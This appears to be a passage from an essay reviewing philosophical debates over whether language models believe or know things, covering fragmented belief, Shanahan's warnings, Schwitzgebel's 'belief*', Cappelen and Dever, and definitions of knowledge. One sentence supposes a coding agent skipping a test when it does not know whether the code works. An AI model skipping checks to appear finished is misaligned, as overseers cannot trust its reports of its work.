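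Elga and Rayo describe a crime witness who picks thin, bearded men out of police lineups but helps a sketch artist draw a fat man with no beard. Gemma is similarly split between producing and checking answers about the Volvo B58, and the task predicts which fragment would be active. But the idea of fragmented belief fits only partly, because a fragment that accepts "BMW Group" as readily as "Volvo Buses" is not coherent.

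### What happens when fragments meet

Bendaña and Mandelbaum suggest that when contradictory fragments in a person become active at once, the mind merges them into one consistent fragment and deletes the weaker belief or moves it elsewhere. They call this speculative but cite some evidence for it. People who have changed their minds often have trouble recalling their earlier opinion, even if they stated it recently, and tend to guess that it was the same as their new one.

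Merging seems to require more than having both pieces of information. The people who read about the warehouse fire could recall the correction, yet many still blamed the paint. A question about fumes may have brought only the first report to mind. Egan adds that some ways of resolving a contradiction are better than others. A sensible person compares the evidence for the two beliefs and drops the one with less support.

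Gemini's forecasts became much more consistent when the questions came in one conversation. Gemini only had to subtract its first answer from 100, so whatever produced the 88 percent in the other conversation may never have become active, even though the result looks like fragments merging.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet's switch from "iron" to "cobalt" is a better example, because both answers were in the text and it kept the one with better support. This was a single case, though, and the first answer may have come from a guess rather than a fragment of belief.

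A more direct test would put two answers from separate conversations into one new prompt. Researchers could show Gemini that it gave a 35 percent chance of a blockade in one conversation and an 88 percent chance of no blockade in another, which implies a 12 percent chance of a blockade, then ask for its view now. If the two views merge, Gemini should settle on one view regardless of which answer it reads first, and its forecasts about shipping insurance should fit that view. If it only makes the numbers consistent, it might average 35 and 12 percent and answer 23.5 percent, while its other forecasts stay the same. The researchers should also try this with two numbers Gemini never produced. If it reconciles those in the same way, the test shows only that it can repair an inconsistency, whether or not the numbers are its own.

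Even a successful merger would not carry over to new conversations, because the model's weights would be unchanged. No stores would have merged by Bendaña and Mandelbaum's standard. Elga and Rayo could simply add a row to the model's access table for prompts that contain both answers.

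## What do philosophers conclude about saying that models believe?

An access table can show when a model gets a fact right or wrong without using the word "believes". Philosophers who agree about every row may still disagree about whether the model believes the fact. Some treat inconsistency as the main obstacle to saying that models have beliefs, while others think it has little to do with the question.

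### Can a system believe what it can't check?

*Talking About Large Language Models* (Shanahan, 2022) gives the best-known warning against saying that models "know" or "believe" things, and its argument does not depend on inconsistency. Shanahan imagines that Alice asks her friend Bob which country is south of Rwanda, and he says he thinks it's Burundi. She then asks a chatbot and gets the same answer. Alice might remark that both of them knew. But Bob, unlike the chatbot, understands that Alice wants to find something out, and if she doubted him he could look it up, ask an expert or argue the point with her.

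The bare model, meaning the weights and the computation that turns a prompt into probabilities, can do none of this. It only models which words are likely to come next. Shanahan argues that knowing "Burundi" is a likely next word is different from knowing that Burundi is south of Rwanda. He compares the first to knowing that "little" is likely to follow "Twinkle, twinkle" in the nursery rhyme. It makes no sense to say that someone who knows this knows that twinkle twinkle little.

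Shanahan argues that to believe anything about the world, a system must be able to revise its beliefs appropriately when it gets evidence from the world. On this argument, a bare model would have no beliefs even if its answers were perfectly consistent. Shanahan accepts that it "encodes", "stores" or "contains" knowledge, as an encyclopedia does.

Goldstein and Levinstein answer a similar argument, based on the philosopher Grace Helton's view that people don't believe something if they can't change their minds about it. A model may seem unable to change its mind because its weights stay fixed after training, but it does respond to evidence in the prompt. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that a model might therefore have beliefs in its activations, even if the information in its weights doesn't count as belief. If so, a model would have no belief about Burundi until Burundi came up in a prompt,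 whereas a person still has beliefs about Burundi while asleep.

In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, Shanahan (2024) explains that the word "belief" is not always appropriate for a model, even where it would be for a person who said the same thing. He never meant to claim that models can't have beliefs. A simple chatbot can't go over to a pot and see whether it is full of water. The word is more appropriate for systems that can see images, more so for those that can search the web or run code, and even more so for robots.

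Many current systems search the web or run code, so the warning applies less strongly to them than it did to the chatbots of 2022. Inconsistency matters for these systems even on Shanahan's account, because once a system can check a claim, we can ask whether it changes its answers in response to what it finds or to something irrelevant, such as the wording of the question.

### Is the behavior steady enough?

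Goldstein and Levinstein are more worried about instability. They think models represent the world, and they find good evidence that models meet five conditions philosophers have proposed for representation, such as that an internal state carries information about something and affects what the system does. But on nearly every theory, a belief must also combine with desires to produce action. If small changes to a prompt can greatly change what a model does, it is hard to describe the model as pursuing a goal.

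The best evidence on the other side comes from coding agents, models that carry out long programming tasks. An agent may split a task into steps, write a plan, run tests and revise the plan when a test fails. The natural explanation is that the agent has beliefs, such as that the bug is in a certain file. Goldstein and Levinstein see three complications: the user sets the agent's goal, each session starts without memory of the last, and training seems to give models a patchwork of tendencies that depend on the prompt. They leave the question open.

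The fact that users set a model's goals is only a weak objection to saying that it has beliefs. A programmer who takes every assignment from her manager still has beliefs about where the bug is. Knowing her goal makes those beliefs easier to infer, because it helps explain why she opened one file and not another. Smolin and Wilder's results suggest that the same is true of models. When their prompts stated how bad each mistake would be, a single degree of belief predicted the most capable models' choices well. The patchwork of tendencies is a bigger problem. If an agent skips a test and we don't know its goals, we can't tell whether it believed the code worked or was just trying to finish quickly.

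Schwitzgebel assesses belief* one claim at a time. In 2025 he concluded that language models in general do not meet his conditions for it. In one of his examples, Claude 3.7 Sonnet named first iron and then cobalt as the element two to the right of manganese, in a single answer on March 11, 2025. In another, ChatGPT 4.5 sometimes said that waffles were better than eggs, sometimes said the opposite and sometimes expressed no preference. He thought it was probably wrong to ascribe a belief* in either case. But he found models very stable and good at drawing connections on common knowledge, such as Paris being the capital of France, and thought this was probably enough for belief*.

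He noted a possible exception, a study in which Sokol and colleagues persuaded models to give up facts of this kind. In their supplementary material, they report that Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 resisted this pressure in all five subject areas, although every model in the main experiment gave way to at least one line of argument. Giving way counts against complete stability, but it matters less to someone who only wants to know what a model will say in an ordinary conversation.

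A representationalist would object that Schwitzgebel should look inside a model before deciding what it believes. He replies with an example about two friends. Trina believes that plaid dungarees are hideous. Jordan says, does and feels the same things about them, but his internal workings are so different that a strict theorist might say Jordan only "schmelieves" this. Anyone buying them birthday presents would want a word for what they have in common. Schwitzgebel thinks this word would be more useful than "believes" in the strict sense, and may be what we meant by "believes" all along.

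Models differ from Jordan in that nobody has shown that they feel anything. Schwitzgebel thinks a system without consciousness could fully meet the conditions for belief* and still be, at best, in between believing and not believing.

He also says that ascribing belief* to a model only has to be good enough for the purpose at hand. Suppose a model names cobalt in 85 of 100 runs. A quiz writer who checks every answer might say that the model believes* the claim, while a teacher who wants to give the model to a class might say that it doesn't. Neither would be wrong, just as someone can be outgoing enough for one job and not for another. But readers who are told only that the model believes* something won't know how consistent its answers are.

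### Starting from ordinary talk

Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, defend the view that models such as ChatGPT have understanding, beliefs, desires, knowledge and intentions in the full sense. They make no claim about consciousness. Millière and Buckner summarize their argument, which runs roughly like this:

1. People can reliably recognize when someone has answered a question.
2. When people use the same skill on ChatGPT, they find that it answers questions.
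3. Answering a question makes sense only as part of a network of beliefs and intentions.
4. So ChatGPT has beliefs and intentions.

Inconsistency is a weak objection to this argument, because people answer questions inconsistently too. Cappelen and Dever argue that a system can invent facts and make reasoning errors and still be an agent, and that these errors often resemble human mistakes.

One objection is that ordinary talk can be loose. Shanahan gives the example "My phone thinks we're in the car park", which nobody means literally. People do sometimes mean what they say about chatbots literally. Shevlin (2026), in *Three frameworks for AI mentality*, cites a survey of more than 3,000 people in 70 countries, about a third of whom said they had at some point believed their chatbot was sentient or conscious. But sincere people can be mistaken. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic)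 Language* (2026) holds that people's judgments about chatbots reflect anthropomorphizing assumptions, which treat chatbots as if they were human. If so, people may not reliably recognize answers when they talk to a chatbot.

The third premise also doesn't show that ChatGPT believes its answers. A quiz contestant who guesses "iron" has answered the question without believing the answer. She must have some beliefs, for instance about what the host asked, but they needn't include any about manganese. So even if Cappelen and Dever are right that ChatGPT has beliefs, we still need evidence, such as the consistency of its answers, to find out what it believes.

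Grzankowski and colleagues also start from ordinary practice, but they treat it as a default that evidence can overturn. Someone who had exchanged letters with a pen pal for a lifetime would conclude that the pen pal had a mind, even without ever seeing them. Grzankowski and colleagues think it would be arbitrary to reject the same conclusion about a machine just because it is a machine.

They then ask whether a model's failures could overturn the default. Their main reply is that a failure can have causes other than a missing ability, as with the r's in "strawberry". They add that people who study a list of words such as "bed", "rest", "tired" and "dream" often remember seeing "sleep", which was not on the list. This mistake suggests that memory works partly by association, but not that these people have no memory. Some facts that models invent may have a similar cause. Grzankowski and colleagues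 concede that a catastrophic enough pattern of errors could be strong evidence against an ability.

Another argument against the default is that a model only predicts the next token, so we don't need to mention beliefs. This works only if the explanations about tokens and beliefs compete and the one about tokens is better. Grzankowski and colleagues doubt both conditions. Describing what happens in Alice's brain when she picks up a map doesn't compete with saying that she wants to find Burundi. And "it predicts the next token" is true whatever the model writes, so it doesn't help us predict whether a model that can name the club where Oasis first played can also name Oasis when asked about the club.

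They themselves propose that models may have "F-beliefs", named after the representationalist philosopher Jerry Fodor. An F-belief is a belief in the representationalist's sense, which may lack the feelings and self-awareness that can accompany human beliefs. They consider the objection that this makes the claim trivial, since anything can have beliefs if we define belief loosely enough. They reply that F-belief is a real kind of mental state, not an arbitrary list of conditions.

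Inconsistency still matters on this proposal, because a state that guides a model's answers under one wording but not another plays only part of the causal role of a belief. Grzankowski and colleagues have good reasons for denying that such failures show that models have no mental states, but those reasons don't show that a model has an F-belief about any particular fact.

### Why the verdict can differ for knowledge

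Some philosophers are more comfortable saying that models know things than that they believe them. This is surprising if knowledge requires belief, because it should then be harder for a model to know something than to believe it. Shanahan thinks it reasonable to speak of the knowledge encoded in a bare model but misleading to speak of its beliefs. Schwitzgebel thinks it reasonable to say that ChatGPT "knows" that Paris is the capital of France, and only "perhaps" that it "believes" this. One reason may be that "knowledge" can also mean information, which a library can contain without having beliefs.

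The answer also depends on how we define knowledge. In *Defining Knowledge*, Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024) adapted five philosophical definitions to language models. Their example was whether a small version of Llama 3 knew that platypuses are mammals.

| Definition of knowledge | What the model needs, if the claim is true | Did Llama 3 know? |
|---|---|---|
| Coherent true belief | It believes the claim and everything that follows from it, and nothing that conflicts with it. | No |
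| Justified true belief | It believes the claim and has a justification for it. | Yes |
| Belief that supports correct predictions | It probably believes the claim and the relevant claims that follow from it. | Yes |
| Belief from intellectual virtue | It believes the claim because it aims at the truth. | Not tested |
| Knowledge as a basic state | The claim is in its "knowledge bank". | Not tested |

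Llama 3 generated statements that platypuses are mammals and have fur. It also generated statements that platypuses lay eggs and that mammals don't, which together imply that platypuses are not mammals. This contradiction was enough for the model to fail the first definition. It met the second because it could generate a step-by-step explanation of why platypuses count as mammals, and the third because "mammals do not lay eggs" is true of most mammals.

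The contradiction is weaker than it looks. Many people who know about platypuses would also answer no to "Do mammals lay eggs?", meaning that mammals generally don't. "Does any mammal lay eggs?" would have been a clearer question. The first definition also requires perfect coherence, which people don't have either.

More controversially, a model might know something without believing it. In 1966 the philosopher Colin Radford described a man who thinks he is only guessing at dates in English history but gets many of them right because he once learned them, though he has forgotten doing so. Radford concluded that the man knows the dates without believing them. A model that calls its answers guesses but usually picks the right one from a list would be a similar case.

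Fierro and colleagues also surveyed 105 people, about half of them philosophers and just over a third computer scientists. Asked whether language models know things now, 54 percent of the philosophers said no and 11 percent said yes. The computer scientists were evenly split, with 31 percent saying no and 34 percent (only about 13 people) saying yes. Asked whether models could know things in theory, 24 percent of the philosophers and 55 percent of the computer scientists said yes.

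Part of the disagreement may come from how the two groups define knowledge. Just over half of the computer scientists agreed that knowledge is true belief, while about half of the philosophers disagreed. The survey left out the definition's coherence requirement, so the computer scientists may have had an easier standard in mind than the one Llama 3 failed.

### Other ways to say it

Jessica (2026), in *A decision theorist walks into a seminar*, describes a talk about how language models make medical decisions. An audience member asked why the speaker had to use the word "beliefs". The speaker replied that it isn't clear people's beliefs are consistent either. A different word might have avoided the argument, but it could have misled the audience in other ways.

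Suppose an invented model correctly completes a passage about Oasis's first gig at the Boardwalk club. When asked where Oasis first played, it names the club in 8 of 8 runs. When asked which band first played there, it names Oasis in 2 of 8 runs if it answers at once and in 8 of 8 if it thinks first. There are at least six ways to report this:

| Vocabulary | Sentence | What a reader might wrongly infer | What a reader would not learn |
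|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary "knows" | The model knows that Oasis first played at the Boardwalk. | It can answer the question in either direction. | It often fails when asked about the club. |
| Belief* | For questions about Oasis, the model believes* that they first played at the Boardwalk. | The model is conscious, if the reader ignores the asterisk. | How it does on questions about the club. |
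| Generalized attitude | The model has a belief-like attitude to the claim that Oasis first played at the Boardwalk. | Researchers have found this attitude inside the model. | In what ways the attitude is like a belief. |
| Graded ascription | The model's attitude to this claim is very belief-like when it answers questions about the band, and less so for questions about the club. | The model is only fairly confident that the claim is true. | How often it fails. |
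| Encoding and recall | The model encodes this fact and recalls it when asked about the band, but usually not when asked about the club unless it thinks first. | The model stores the fact as a sentence that it can look up. | Whether it uses the fact in other tasks. |
| No mental words | The model outputs "the Boardwalk" in 8 of 8 runs when the prompt names the band. It outputs "Oasis" in 2 of 8 runs when the prompt names the club, or 8 of 8 if it first generates other text. | The model is only repeating memorized strings. | What it will do with a new question. |

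The sentence with "believes*" needs the qualifier "for questions about Oasis". If the model names the wrong band in six of eight runs, it often denies something that plainly follows from the claim, so it doesn't meet the conditions for "believes*" in general. Schwitzgebel also expects people to drop the asterisk. He imagines a robot nursing assistant that goes to the drawer where it left some pills, unaware that someone has moved them. He expects that people will naturally say the robot "thinks" the pills are there, and that the meaning of "belief" will change to fit this usage.

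Chalmers uses the term "generalized propositional attitudes" for states that resemble beliefs and desires but may lack some features of the human kind. He hopes researchers will find such attitudes by studying what happens inside models, which doesn't mean that anyone has found one yet. The results for the invented model come only from its answers, although Friedman and Duede would consider answers the right place to start.

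Shevlin, who co-wrote *Deflating Deflationism*, favors graded ascription. He suggests a state can be more or less like a belief in several respects, including how well it responds to evidence, how widely it figures in inferences and how much emotion comes with it. Human beliefs vary in these ways too. People with Capgras delusion are convinced that an impostor has replaced a close relative, but often don't work out what else would have to be true. His approach can also distinguish a language model from a chess computer, whose belief-like states are only about chess.

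Saying that a model partly believes a claim is easy to confuse with saying how confident it is of the claim. A model could be 99 percent confident of a claim but only partly believe it, because it fails to use the claim in most inferences. There is no agreed way to combine the respects in which a model does and doesn't believe a claim into a single grade, so a writer has to list them separately.

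Another option is to say that the model plays a character who knows where Oasis first performed. Shanahan and colleagues proposed describing this as role play so that people could use words such as "believes" without treating the model as human. Shevlin objects that role play normally requires an actor whose real beliefs and intentions explain what the character does. Text can lack a single author, as in a Surrealist game in which each player adds to a story after seeing only part of it. Models that have only been pretrained drift between voices, and Shevlin thinks the game describes them better than it describes current assistants, which keep a fairly steady character while they look things up and work with other systems.

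The sentence about encoding and recall is the most informative description of this model's failure, and it doesn't require a theory of belief. But it covers only the questions researchers asked.

In *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, Ibrahim and Cheng (2025) analyzed hundreds of thousands of research articles and found that human terms for language models are common and becoming more so. They accept that these terms are often useful, but worry about the assumptions behind them, such as the assumption that researchers should evaluate models with tests designed for people. Saying that a model "knows" something can encourage this mistake. A teacher who hears a pupil say that Oasis first played at the Boardwalk has little reason to ask the question in reverse, and a researcher who treats a model like a pupil might never discover the reversal curse.

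Avoiding mental words completely is difficult, since even "thinking" has become a technical term, and it makes a model's behavior harder to predict. Someone who hears that the invented model believes Oasis first played at the Boardwalk would expect it to correct an article that says they first played in London, and can test this by showing it the article. The counts alone give no particular reason to expect a correction.
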